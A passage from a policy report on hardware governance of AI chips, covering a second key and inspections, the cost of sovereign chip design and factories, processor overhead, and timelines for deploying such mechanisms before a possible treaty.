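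A national regulator could introduce the second key and the inspections without the chip makers' agreement. Open designs and logs need the chip makers' cooperation, which large buyers are better placed to get. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems, advises organisations to approach chip makers while they are still planning a chip, because security features take years to develop and buyers cannot add their requirements later.

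Most governments could afford a jointly designed chip. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written for the British government, estimates that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture. A new factory costs about $20 billion, so a bloc without one would have to pay for it or accept chips made under inspection in another bloc's factory.

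Buyers would pay more for a device with two guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie think the second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, but that this would not make the proposal unworkable. On a $600 million cluster, the overhead would rise from $30 million to $60 million, which a laboratory might accept if its competitors had to pay it too.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If governments commissioned them at the start of 2027, they would become common in data centres between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A treaty signed before then would have to work with the chips laboratories already own.
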